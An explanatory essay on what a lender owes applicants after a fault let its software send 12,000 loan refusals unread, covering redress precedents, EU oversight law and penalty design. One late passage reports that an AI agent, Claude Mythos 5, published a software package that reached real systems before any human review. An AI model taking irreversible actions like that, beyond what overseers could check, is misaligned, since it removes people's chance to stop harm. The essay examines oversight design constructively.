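> On [date] we refused your application for a loan. Our software made this decision. A member of our staff should have read it before we sent it to you, but because of a fault nobody did. The fault affected about 12,000 applicants between 3 and 26 March, and we have now repaired it. We do not yet know whether we were right to refuse you. A member of staff will read your application, and we will write to you with the result by 30 April, whatever it is. You do not need to do anything. If you are facing eviction, court action or another urgent problem, you can call [number] and we will read your application within one working day. If you think we overlooked something, such as a second job or a recent payslip, you can send it to [address]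 by 10 April. If you apply to us again, we will not count this refusal against you. We will never ask you for a fee or a password for this review.

The notice leaves out two statements that companies like to include. "We have no evidence that anyone was harmed" is true on 31 March only because nobody has looked, and "we take this matter seriously" gives the applicant nothing to act on. The notice also avoids suggesting that the applicant will probably get the loan, because most applicants will not.

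The lender should send the second notice as soon as it has decided each case, without waiting to finish them all. An applicant it should have approved would receive this.

> We have now read the application that we refused on [date]. We made a mistake and should have approved it. Our software treated your second job as a sign of unstable income, which our lending rules do not allow. You can still have the loan. The enclosed page gives the terms and explains how to tell us about any costs the refusal caused you. Taking the loan does not affect your right to claim them or to complain. We corrected our own records on [date] and told [broker] to correct theirs. If you tell us of anyone else who relied on the refusal, we will write to them.

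Applicants who were correctly refused also need a second notice, or they will not know whether the lender has forgotten them. It should state that a member of staff has read the application, give the specific reason for the refusal, and explain how to challenge it. If the original letter gave the wrong reason, the notice should say so in its first paragraph, because an applicant who sees the word "refused" again may stop reading.

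Brokers should receive a list of reference numbers on the same day as the first notice, and a corrected list when the review ends. The supplier needs the version number of the update and the setting it changed. Regulators should get the dates, the numbers and the plan for the review even if no deadline applies, because the lender will ask them to believe its account of the findings. A person at the lender should call each organisation and write down who confirmed receipt.

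## What is owed to people harmed by decisions nobody checked?

An applicant whom the lender wrongly refused on 10 March may learn in late April that the loan is available after all. By then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost a flat over unpaid rent, and approving the loan does not undo either harm.

The lender may owe this person a new decision, a reversal of the old decision's effects, and compensation for losses it cannot reverse. The new decision would be to approve the loan. To reverse the old decision's effects, the lender would refund a fee and delete the refusal from a shared credit file. Compensation would cover the remaining losses, such as extra interest or the cost of losing a home. A damaged credit record often needs both reversal and compensation, because deleting an entry in May does not change the price another company charged in April after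 seeing it.

Three governments have had to provide redress on a much larger scale after computer systems helped them accuse people of owing money. Michigan's and Australia's systems applied fixed rules, and the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to choose which applications its officials would check. None of these systems resembled today's AI models. Michigan and Australia had left human checks out of the design, whereas the lender had a check that stopped working. The cases are still useful because the people affected needed the same kinds of redress.

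### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Bridge Michigan describes it as designed to operate without human oversight. In many cases the software alone decided that a claimant had committed fraud, and in others it passed the case to an investigator. The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for findings made by the software alone and those involving an investigator.

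| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The 93 per cent error rate that many accounts give is based on only the first 22,427 cases, as Associated Press (2017) reported at the time.

The reversal rate was about half as high when staff took part. Investigators may have dropped the weakest accusations before the review. But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random, so the two groups of cases may have differed from the start.

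Staff relied on the same faulty rule as the software. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversals in cases involving staff to averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Somebody who worked only in January and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned wages in March. An investigator who accepted the averaged figure would confirm the accusation even after reading the file carefully.

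These percentages do not show how many people owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The agency also reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some findings were reversed because evidence was missing.

Far fewer people received refunds than had a finding reversed. After the first batch of reviews, FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported refunds for 2,571 people, roughly one for every eight reversed cases. The agency found a similar proportion in the cases involving staff, where people often got no refund because it had never collected the penalty. Refunds eventually totalled about $20.8 million. A lawyer for the claimants told Michigan Public (2017) that this was "a drop in the bucket" and pointed to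 the state's own audited accounts. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

Changing a decision does not always stop its effects. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a woman whom the state unemployment agency had cleared of fraud. The agency was taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks towards a debt of almost $2,600. She may still have owed the money if the debt was for an honest overpayment, but if it came from the fraud finding, the agency was collecting on a decision it had already corrected.

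### Robodebt and its two settlements

Australia's government made a similar mistake with annual income. Between 2015 and 2019, its Robodebt scheme took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and lived on benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$13,000. The government issued debts to people who could not explain such a difference.

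The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, in some cases by taking tax refunds or money from bank accounts. It kept using income averaging to calculate debts even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the method and the government's own legal advice was that it was unlawful.

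In November 2020, according to The Conversation, the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* adds that the interest payment included legal costs and that the government could not pursue certain people for invalid debts. The interest came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid. That may be fair compensation for temporarily losing a small sum, but it is very little for somebody who became ill or lost a home.

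A royal commission later made public thousands of documents about what officials had known. Two members of the class action used them to challenge the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The court approved this in June 2026. The total includes A$475 million for compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The court awarded A$35 million of the compensation money to the company that had funded the case.

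The new settlement lets most eligible people choose how to claim. Those who paid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without providing evidence. Others with an unlawful debt can take A$1,000 if they show that it caused them a loss. Both groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which requires evidence but can lead to a larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The fixed payments should be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by July 2028.

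People who received a Robodebt notice get no compensation if their debt was based on income details they supplied themselves. Some objected that they had suffered too, but the judge considered the exclusion fair. The 11,538 applicants the lender correctly refused are in a similar position, and the lender owes them compensation only if the lapse itself harmed them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

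The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as if they had abused childcare benefits. Some lost the benefit over the slightest irregularity and had to repay large sums. In December 2020, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had harmed. Parents who passed a quick test received this money at once, and a fuller assessment could then increase the amount. Parents with further losses, such as income or a home, could make an individual claim afterwards.

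The Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), counts 69,577 applicants and 43,753 recognised victims by the end of 2025. The average award was about €40,400, and about 60 per cent of recognised parents received only the minimum.

*Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), a set of government answers to the Dutch lower house, states that the fuller assessment recognised 14,805 parents whom the quick test had missed, about a third of all recognised victims. Paying quickly was still sensible, but only because parents who failed the quick test could get a second assessment.

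Individual claims for further losses moved much more slowly. By early 2026, about 9,000 parents were waiting for the committee that assessed actual losses. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, estimates that this route would have taken at least another 10 to 20 years. The government is now directing these parents to two schemes that pay standard amounts for particular kinds of loss. Settlements in one scheme average more than €76,000, so €30,000 was far too little for some families.

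Courts had tried to speed up the work by setting deadlines, but the authorities missed 14,083 of 17,937, nearly four in five. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that penalties for late decisions were no longer an effective incentive. The delay also increased the cost, because parents receive €500 for every half-year until their assessment, and the government owes interest on late payments. Redress came too late for some people, and a scheme for surviving relatives covers 541 applicants who have died.

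The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, of which just over €1.7 billion was basic compensation. Other spending included administration, payments to children and help with debts. The total budget is €11.3 billion, and about a quarter of what the government expects to spend from 2026 onwards is for running the schemes.

### Who fails to apply?

Unlike the first Robodebt settlement, the second required people to register. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants. The registration rate was about 34 per cent, which the judge called "neither impressively high nor troublingly low". He noted that many group members probably struggle with any kind of bureaucracy.

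Those who suffered most may be among the people who fail to apply. If a wrong refusal led to an eviction, the lender no longer has the applicant's current address. Others may distrust the organisation, lack the documents, or assume that an official-looking letter brings more bad news. Even when a Michigan agency knew whom it owed refunds, it could not reach them all. In February 2019, about 500 people had still not claimed their money, and the governor asked the public to help find them, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

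Requiring people to apply can also create unnecessary work. More than a third of Dutch applicants were not recognized as victims, but the authorities still had to deal with their applications.

Automatic payment is better whenever the organisation's records identify both the person and the amount. The Dutch government pays automatically in a smaller scheme for people whom officials wrongly accused of deliberate or grossly negligent errors with other benefits. About 4,800 of them had received money by the end of 2025. Cheques in the US foreclosure settlement also went out without an application, and most of the money reached borrowers.

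The lender can refund fees and correct credit files without asking anyone to apply. It does need to ask what a replacement loan cost, but it can do so in the letter announcing the corrected decision and accept a copy of the loan agreement as evidence. If someone doesn't reply, the lender should try phoning them before treating their loss as zero.

The lender should not gain when people fail to claim compensation. Any compensation left when the second Robodebt scheme closes goes back to the government. This is reasonable if every claimant has received full payment, but it also means the government may save money when people don't register. The lender should keep unclaimed payments available for several years and have someone outside the finance department decide when to stop looking for recipients.

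### Individual findings or flat payments?

Reviewing each case costs money that the lender could otherwise give to applicants. Suppose 3.85 per cent of the 12,000 refusals were wrong, as the lender's corrected sample suggested. Suppose also that each wrong refusal cost the applicant $2,000 on average, and that reviewing a refusal costs $150. The table compares a perfect review with dividing the same budget equally among all applicants.

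| | Individual review | Equal payments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing | $1.80 million | $0 |
| Paid to the 462 harmed applicants | $0.92 million | $0.10 million |
| Paid to the other 11,538 | $0 | $2.62 million |
| Total | $2.72 million | $2.72 million |
| Average payment to a harmed applicant | $2,000 | $227 |

The review uses two thirds of the budget, but equal payments to everyone would cover only about 11 per cent of a harmed applicant's loss, and over 96 per cent of the money would go to people who had lost nothing. Paying everyone $2,000 would cost $24 million.

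Flat payments make more sense when errors are very common or losses are small. Let *c* be the cost of reviewing a case, *L* the average loss and *p* the share of people harmed. Reviewing everyone and compensating those harmed costs *c* + *pL* per case, while paying everyone in full costs *L*. Paying everyone is therefore cheaper when

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

With the lender's figures, paying everyone would be cheaper only if more than 92.5 per cent of the refusals were wrong. Robodebt's refunds met this condition, because every debt based solely on income averaging was unlawful. At the lender's error rate, the average loss would have to be below about $156 for paying everyone to be cheaper.

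But real reviews miss people. If reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong refusals, about 370 applicants receive $2,000 each and 92 receive nothing. The average for all harmed applicants falls to about $1,600, still seven times the flat payment. Dividing what the review cost equally would give harmed applicants more on average only if the review missed more than about 92 per cent of them. The higher average does not help the 92 missed applicants, who would have received $227 each under the flat payment, so the lender still needs a second reading and a way to challenge the result.

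Delay can also affect whether a flat payment or an exact one is better. If a harmed applicant has to borrow at 30 per cent interest while waiting, $227 now is worth about as much as $2,000 in eight years. The lender can finish its review in weeks, so waiting for an exact payment costs the applicant much less than the shortfall from a flat one. For a Dutch parent facing a queue of 10 to 20 years, an early standard payment could easily be worth more than an exact one. When a small payment today would prevent an eviction, the harm from waiting is greater than the interest. The lender should then pay early, even if it has not finished calculating the loss.

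A flat payment to everyone also leaves the lender's wrong refusals in place. An applicant who receives $227 still does not have the loan and may still have the refusal on file.

Standard amounts are more useful after the review has found who was harmed. Suppose 400 of the 462 applicants lost $500 each, and the other 62 lost about $11,700 each. The average is still about $2,000, but paying everyone that amount would give most people four times their loss and leave the 62 almost $10,000 short. The lender could offer $500 without asking for evidence and assess larger claims individually. If each assessment cost $1,000, assessing the 62 larger claims would cost $62,000, compared with $462,000 for assessing all 462. This works only if applicants know they can claim more, since somebody with urgent bills may accept $500 before working out what the refusal cost them.

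### When may the lender close the case?

The lender can close its remediation when it has accounted for all 12,000 refusals. Every applicant should have a decision, and those wrongly refused should have had their records corrected and received any money due. Somebody outside the project should check a sample of closed cases with the bank, the credit bureau and the applicants, because a cheque may not arrive and the bureau may not delete an entry when asked.

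Some people will still be impossible to reach. The Dutch authorities call at different times and send cards asking parents to get in touch. If this fails, they make the assessment from the information they have. The lender can do the same, since it does not need an applicant's reply to correct a file.

A deadline for claims lets the lender plan the remaining work, but it should allow exceptions. In the second Robodebt settlement, the court accepted people who registered up to ten weeks late and reinstated 531 who had opted out. The Dutch government received 286 claims for further losses in the two months after its main deadline. It considers the circumstances before rejecting a late claim. The lender could handle numbers like these without keeping the whole operation open.

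The lender should reopen the remediation if new evidence shows that it missed a group of people, applied a wrong rule or seriously underestimated the harm, or if the evidence gives people grounds for a new kind of claim. The Robodebt documents gave people such grounds because they supported an allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. A single late complaint needs only its own review, but if three complaints in September all concern joint applications, the lender should search for every joint application in the affected set. It does not have to reread the other letters unless the cause of the problem could have affected them too.

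In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The responsible minister called the report inaccurate and incomplete because postal records show that a standard letter was sent, but not whether or how the parent responded. She refused to reassess the parents, citing the delay and distress this would cause and an earlier promise that they could keep their compensation.

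Keeping that promise is right, since many parents will have spent the money in good faith. Australia's government likewise agreed not to recover payments from the first Robodebt settlement when the court set it aside. But Dutch officials might have avoided some of the doubtful awards if they had consulted the postal database, which auditors have since judged reliable, alongside the parents' accounts from the beginning.

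People who settle need protection in case the settlement turns out to be incomplete or wrong. Members of the Tweede Kamer (2026) asked the government about parents who had signed agreements and later noticed missing losses or incorrect calculations. The lender's settlement letter should therefore list the losses it covers and let the applicant claim for any that neither side knew about. If the lender miscalculated, it should pay the difference without requiring the applicant to return the original payment first.

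## Does review after the fact count as oversight?

By the end of April the lender has read all 12,000 refusals and corrected the errors it found. A regulator then asks whether people oversaw the decisions the system made in March. The lender would like to say yes, because a person has now read every refusal. An applicant who lost a flat on 5 April would say that nobody read theirs in time to help.

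Both are partly right. The lender's review counts as oversight of the system and of any refusal whose effects the lender can still change, but not of effects that were complete before anyone looked.

### The argument against

The case against counting late review has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To oversee an output, somebody must be able to change the outcome before it takes full effect.
2. A later review cannot change effects that are already complete.
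3. A later review is therefore not oversight of outputs whose effects are complete.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a process and able to intervene in it, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. On their account, an overseer can affect a particular output only if the intervention can come before the output takes effect, however much time has passed since the system produced it. If the lender held each day's refusals overnight and read them the next morning, Baum and Laux would count this as real-time supervision with a delay. If staff read the refusals after posting them, they can change how the system treats later applicants but not the decisions it has already made.

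The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, also emphasizes timing. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) accepts that oversight can happen at several stages, but describes the period before an output takes effect as the critical window.

Audits show that late review can be oversight of an organisation or a system, which is consistent with the argument. An auditor examines a year that is over, and most people would call this oversight, but the auditor is overseeing the company's managers and record-keeping. The auditor can't change last year's sales but can still change the accounts, because the audit normally comes before they are published.

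Appeals are a harder case, since a higher court supervises lower courts even though it acts after the trial, sometimes years later. It can do so because most judgments take effect gradually. The losing side may not have paid yet, or the prisoner may have years left to serve. An appeal is oversight of whatever the court can still change. If the prisoner has already served the whole sentence, the court can clear their name but cannot give back the time.

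Most AI outputs also have some effects that are not yet complete when they are reviewed. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses an applicant, who then takes a three-year loan elsewhere that costs an extra $60 a month, or $2,160 in total. If the lender offers the right loan after two months, and the applicant can repay the other one early without a charge, the correction prevents $2,040 of the loss. After 30 months, it would prevent only $360. The argument that review comes too late is sound for effects that are complete, but it has to be applied to each effect of an output separately.

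Early review is not enough either. If staff had clicked "approved" on every March refusal without opening it, they would have acted in time but provided no oversight. Baum and Laux treat a compulsory approval as one more step in making the decision, and do not count it as oversight unless the person exercises real judgement. Carefully reviewing a refusal in April could help the applicant more than approving it unread in March.

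### A different use of the words

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood draw the line almost the other way round. They use "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. "Oversight" happens afterwards, or consists of policy and governance, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to prevent the next one. In these terms the lender's reading step was a control, and its April review is a clear example of oversight. A detective control would also count as oversight.

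The use of "oversight" to include review after the fact comes partly from research on company boards. Directors oversee a company by monitoring what other people do, and a board that meets quarterly sees most decisions long after they take effect. Manheim and Homewood extend the idea to AI by classifying appeals, liability for harm and the later correction of wrong decisions as "remedial" oversight.

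But they do not keep strictly to the line between before and after. They also describe "active oversight", in which people watch a system in real time and step in before it causes problems. Their example of a production line shows why the boundary is hard to draw. A quality inspector who rejects faulty goods can be described as overseeing an automated process from outside, or as part of a larger process that includes the inspection. Managers choose which description to use, and the choice doesn't change the inspector's work.

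Other works also use "oversight" broadly. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) defines human oversight as measures to limit harm to people "during and after the operation" of a system, and lists appeals, audits and sampling of past decisions among them. Gaube and colleagues allow for interventions in real time, on a schedule or when a certain condition arises. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) treats periodic review as oversight in its study of tutors who read records of students' conversations with an AI and give feedback on its answers.

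The two sides largely agree about what a late review can achieve. Manheim and Homewood write that the main limit on retrospective oversight is whether anyone can reverse the action, or at least sufficiently reduce its consequences. People who don't count late review as oversight make nearly the same argument. So whether the review is called oversight does not affect how carefully the lender should read the refusals, how fast it should work or what it owes the applicants.

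The word "oversight" matters when somebody else relies on it. A law may require human oversight, a contract with a broker may promise it, or the lender's website may tell applicants that a person oversees every refusal. Most applicants would take that promise to mean that somebody checks the refusal before they receive it. The lender can avoid the ambiguity by saying that nobody read these refusals before they went out and that staff had read all of them by 30 April.

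### What EU law requires

EU law has no single rule on when a person must act. The AI Act's strictest timing rules concern remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces.

| Rule | When a person must act | What follows if they do not, or if they refuse approval |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(1) to (4): high-risk systems | While the system is in use, with measures that suit the risk | The act has no procedure for approving an output later. |
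| AI Act, Article 14(5): remote biometric identification | Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. | Acting on the match breaks the rule, unless an exception applies. |
| AI Act, Article 5(3): live identification by police in public places | A court or independent authority must approve beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. | Police must stop, and delete the data, results and outputs. |
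| AI Act, Article 26(10): searching recorded material for a suspect or convicted person | Police must apply for approval beforehand or within 48 hours. | Police must stop, and delete the linked personal data. |
| GDPR, Article 22: significant decisions about people | During the decision or, where the law permits an automated one, usually when the person asks | The decision counts as solely automated. |

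Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows that the July 2026 amendments left these passages of the AI Act unchanged. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027. They will cover systems already on the market by then only if somebody substantially modifies them later, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An old credit system could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years. But the act's definition of a substantial modification includes unplanned changes that affect compliance with requirements such as human oversight, so an update that disabled a reading step in 2028 might bring the system under the rules.

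#### Oversight while a system is in use

Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system "during the period in which they are in use". The phrase refers to systems, not individual outputs. The lender is still using its system in April, so it could argue that reading the March refusals is oversight during use. Overseers must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and "reverse" suggests that the output already exists.

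This reading has limits, because Article 14 also states that oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks and that the measures must suit the level of risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that the timing of oversight depends on the assessment of those risks. Reviewing an action afterwards can be enough if the remaining risk is acceptable, but not on its own if the action is irreversible and would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The paper's examples of irreversible actions include emailing outsiders, moving money and deploying code.

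That interpretation is sensible, but it does not help an organisation that changes its mind after a lapse. If the assessment required someone to read each refusal before the lender sent it, reading the refusals in April does not meet that requirement. The lender would have to show that later review would have been adequate all along, which is difficult when some applicants needed the money for overdue rent.

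Good records do not solve this problem. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not merely one who is present. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a well-structured record can be evidence of oversight but does not fulfil the duty by itself. A perfect log of the April reading would show that staff could correct refusals in April, but not whether anyone could have stopped one in March.

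#### Two readers before action, and approval after it

Article 14(5) is much stricter. Where it applies, two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, so a later check cannot satisfy the rule. The article exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so *AI Agents Under EU Law* overstates the obligation by calling it absolute.

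By contrast, the rules on police use of biometric systems do accept late approval, but they support the lender less than they first appear to. The court or authority approves the use of the system, not a match that has already led to an arrest. Both rules also forbid decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. Police are supposed to hold back the most serious consequences until they have other evidence, so refusing approval can still make a difference.

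Deleting a match does not undo all its effects. An officer who has seen it will remember it, and a person who spent an afternoon in custody has still lost that time. The law allows this risk only with a short deadline, an outside authority with binding powers, and a fixed consequence if that authority denies approval. If late approval were enough in general, the act would not need these exceptions. The lender has no such exception, and no outside authority was ready to rule on its refusals within 48 hours.

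#### Solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's introductory text is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if another law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

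Before 3 March, the lender could argue that its refusals were not solely automated because a reader could hold each one back. From 3 March the refusals were solely automated, and reading them in April does not change that. If the lender had relied entirely on its readers to stay outside Article 22, it may have had no legal basis for sending any of the 12,000 letters, including the correct ones. But if one of the exceptions applies, the law requires a later human review as a safeguard, even though that review does not replace the check that was missed.

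The readers also have to do a real review. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, explains that "solely" automated means without meaningful human intervention. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the authority's later guidance requires appropriate timing and expects reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond those the algorithm uses.

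Baum and Laux note that in *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case named after a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender or other third party draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. Suppose the lender buys scores from an agency and refuses nearly everyone below 600. The automated decision may then happen when the agency calculates the score, before the letter is written. A reader who only compares the letter with the score would be too late, even if they read the letter before it was sent. To affect the decision, the reader would have to consider the applicant's circumstances and be free to depart from the score.

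### Timely detection in auditing

Auditors have had to decide when a late check is good enough. Under the PCAOB standard, a control is deficient if it does not allow employees to prevent or detect errors "on a timely basis" in the normal course of their work. The standard sets no number of days. The test is whether the company catches the error before it publishes accounts containing it, so a check in January can be timely for a mistake made the previous March.

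NC Treasurer, the website of North Carolina's state treasurer, gives the example of a company whose security tags fail to prevent theft from its warehouse. If staff later count the goods properly and in time, the accounts will still show the right amount, so the failed tags do not create a material weakness. But the count does not bring back the stolen goods, so whether it came in time depends on whether the company was trying to protect its accounts or its goods.

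The lender needs to protect both its record of how many loans it wrongly refused and the applicant's chance of getting the money. A review in April is early enough to correct the record before the annual report, but the applicant may need the money within days. The lender could truthfully tell its auditor that it caught the errors in time, even if the review came far too late to help a tenant facing eviction.

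Two other parts of the standard count against an improvised review. The first is that employees must be able to find errors in the course of their assigned work, and in March nobody at the lender was assigned to reread refusals after they were sent. The second is that the auditor's own tests are not part of the company's controls, so a company cannot claim that its controls worked because an outsider found the mistake. Likewise, the lender should not take credit for a control if it learned of the lapse from a journalist.

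### Ratification in agency law

Agency law offers a better precedent for late approval. An *agent* acts on behalf of someone else, the *principal*. If an employee buys a van for a company without permission, the company can accept the purchase afterwards, which is called *ratification*. The law then generally treats the purchase as authorised from the start. The lender might hope to ratify its March refusals in the same way.

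The limits on ratification apply here only by analogy, because software is not a legal agent. A principal who ratifies an act without knowing the important facts is generally not bound by the ratification. If a manager at the lender signed one page on 27 March approving all 12,000 refusals, the manager would know almost nothing about any of them, which is the same problem as robo-signing.

Ratification also cannot unfairly harm third parties, for example by taking away rights they acquired in the meantime. It can come too late if the law required an authorised act by a certain date. In 1994 the US Supreme Court dismissed a case brought by the Federal Election Commission because the commission needed the Solicitor General's permission to file and got it only after the 90-day deadline had passed. The lender should apply the same principle to its own deadlines. If applicants have 60 days to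 challenge a refusal, the period should start when they receive the result of the late review. Otherwise somebody refused on 3 March would lose the right to object by early May, possibly within days of learning that anything was wrong.

Even a perfect ratification would give the lender less than it wants. The law can backdate permission, which is a legal status, but whether a person carried out a check is a matter of fact. In April the lender can adopt a refusal as its own considered decision, but that doesn't change the fact that nobody read the letter in March.

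### Scheduled and improvised reviews

Suppose the lender had always re-examined a tenth of its refusals each week, including throughout March. Those weekly checks would have a much better claim to count as oversight than the review it organised after 26 March, even though both took place after the lender had sent the refusals.

A scheduled review does not depend on anyone noticing a failure. JPMorgan discovered its surveillance gaps only because it happened to be connecting to a new exchange. If one lapse in four goes unnoticed, reviews that begin only when someone notices a lapse will miss at least a quarter of them, however thorough each review is. People also write the rules of a scheduled review before they know which findings will be embarrassing. And staff who know a review is coming have a reason to be careful.

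For such an arrangement, the EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of decisions, such as 10 per cent, including both favourable and unfavourable ones. Organisations should also review their oversight whenever they update the system. If the lender had done this on 3 March, it would probably have found within a day that refusals were no longer waiting for a person to read them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* likewise argues for continuously assessing whether human control works, because otherwise human oversight can fail to protect people and may even leave them worse off.

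A scheduled sample, however, like any sample, leaves most of the people harmed without a correction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a similar criticism of supervision based on overall performance, which can cover a large system but "sees individual harm late". The lender needs the scheduled review to find the problem and the full review to correct it.

### When a late review deserves partial credit

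A yes-or-no answer would treat a full review in April the same as no review at all. It is more useful to give partial credit towards a claim that people oversaw the outputs. The review should meet these conditions:

- Somebody can still change the outcome, or a substantial part of it.
- The review covers the whole affected set, or enough of it for the claim being made.
- The reviewer has the information needed to judge the output, has no stake in finding it correct, and can reverse it or require someone else to.

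Review after the fact should count as oversight only for effects that the reviewer could still change. The record should include the date of the review so that nobody mistakes it for the check that was missed during the failure.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to help compare reviews. The lender reviews all 12,000 refusals, so coverage is 1. Staff and an AI model both read them and, if their mistakes are independent, detect about 414 of the 462 wrong ones, or 90 per cent. If a correction in April removes 70 per cent of the harm on average, the result is 1 × 0.90 × 0.70, or 63 per cent. If the lender waits until autumn and can then remove only 30 per cent, the result falls to 27 per cent, even though the detection rate is the same.

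The measure does not show how benefits are distributed. A result of 63 per cent could mean that most applicants recover most of their losses, or that some recover everything and others nothing. It also leaves out the reviewer's independence, though a biased reviewer may report excellent figures. It works best as a warning that a high score on one factor cannot make up for a very low score on another.

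The conditions lead to different results for different outputs.

| | Loan refusal | Completed foreclosure | Published software package |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the outcome still change?** | Mostly, if the applicant still needs the loan | Fees and credit records can, but the home usually belongs to someone else | The publisher can remove the package, but not undo what it did on machines that ran it |
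| **Is coverage adequate?** | Yes, staff read all 12,000 | No, consultants had finished only a small share of the files at most servicers | Only if the review also finds the machines that ran the package |
| **Is the reviewer informed, independent and able to reverse?** | Yes, if a separate team has the March file and can approve the loan | Partly, since servicers paid the consultants, who could only recommend redress | Partly, since the publisher has no power over other people's machines |
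| **Credit** | Substantial, but it shrinks every week | Some for the money, very little for the home | None for machines that have already run it |

The foreclosure review also included borrowers whose foreclosures were still in progress. A reviewer with the power to halt the sale could have changed the most important outcome for them. Such a review would deserve much more credit as oversight than a review of a completed sale, even if the same person read both files on the same day.

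The package that Claude Mythos 5 published reached 15 real systems within about an hour. A reviewer who read the model's transcript the next morning would have been quick by most standards but still too late. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends a confirmation step before actions like publishing a package, or a way to undo them where that is technically possible. Another option is to delay the effect. If every package an agent wrote were held for a day before publication, the same morning review would come in time.

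A delay would help the lender just as much. It could post each refusal the day after the system made it, so that staff could read it first. If staff fell behind, the letters would wait. Applicants would hear a day later, which is a drawback, but a small one compared with discovering a wrong refusal in late April.

### Would late review make controls optional?

Giving credit for late review could tempt organisations to skip the check and wait to see whether anyone notices. Suppose reading a refusal costs the lender $150 whether staff do it on time or late, so reading all 12,000 costs $1.8 million. If the lender skips the reading, has a one-in-four chance of discovery, and can then settle the matter with a late review, its expected cost falls to $450,000, while the applicants bear most of the risk.

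The answer is to penalise the lapse itself, whether or not the review finds any harm. Let *C* be the cost of the check and *q* the chance of discovery. Skipping the check no longer pays if the penalty is greater than

*C*(1 − *q*)/*q*

which for the lender is $5.4 million. The calculation leaves out redress, which would add to the cost of skipping if the lender had to pay it.

Regulators can impose such penalties. JPMorgan paid about $448 million although its own review reported no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* goes further and claims that the size of the penalty courts will enforce determines whether anyone can certify that Article 14's human override works. If that penalty is too small, a company may save money by having an overseer in name only.

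Manheim and Homewood warn that companies have reasons to hide failures, or at least not to look very hard for them. A lender that discovers an accidental lapse and faces a $9 million penalty for admitting it may keep quiet. The penalty should therefore be much smaller for a company that reports its own lapse and reviews the outputs promptly. The table shows one set of penalties that would work.

| What the lender does | Calculation | Expected cost |
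|---|---|---|
| It reads the refusals on time. | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| It misses the check, reports the lapse and reads them late. | $1.8 million + $0.5 million | $2.3 million |
| It misses the check and hides the lapse. | ¼ × ($1.8 million + $9 million) | $2.7 million |

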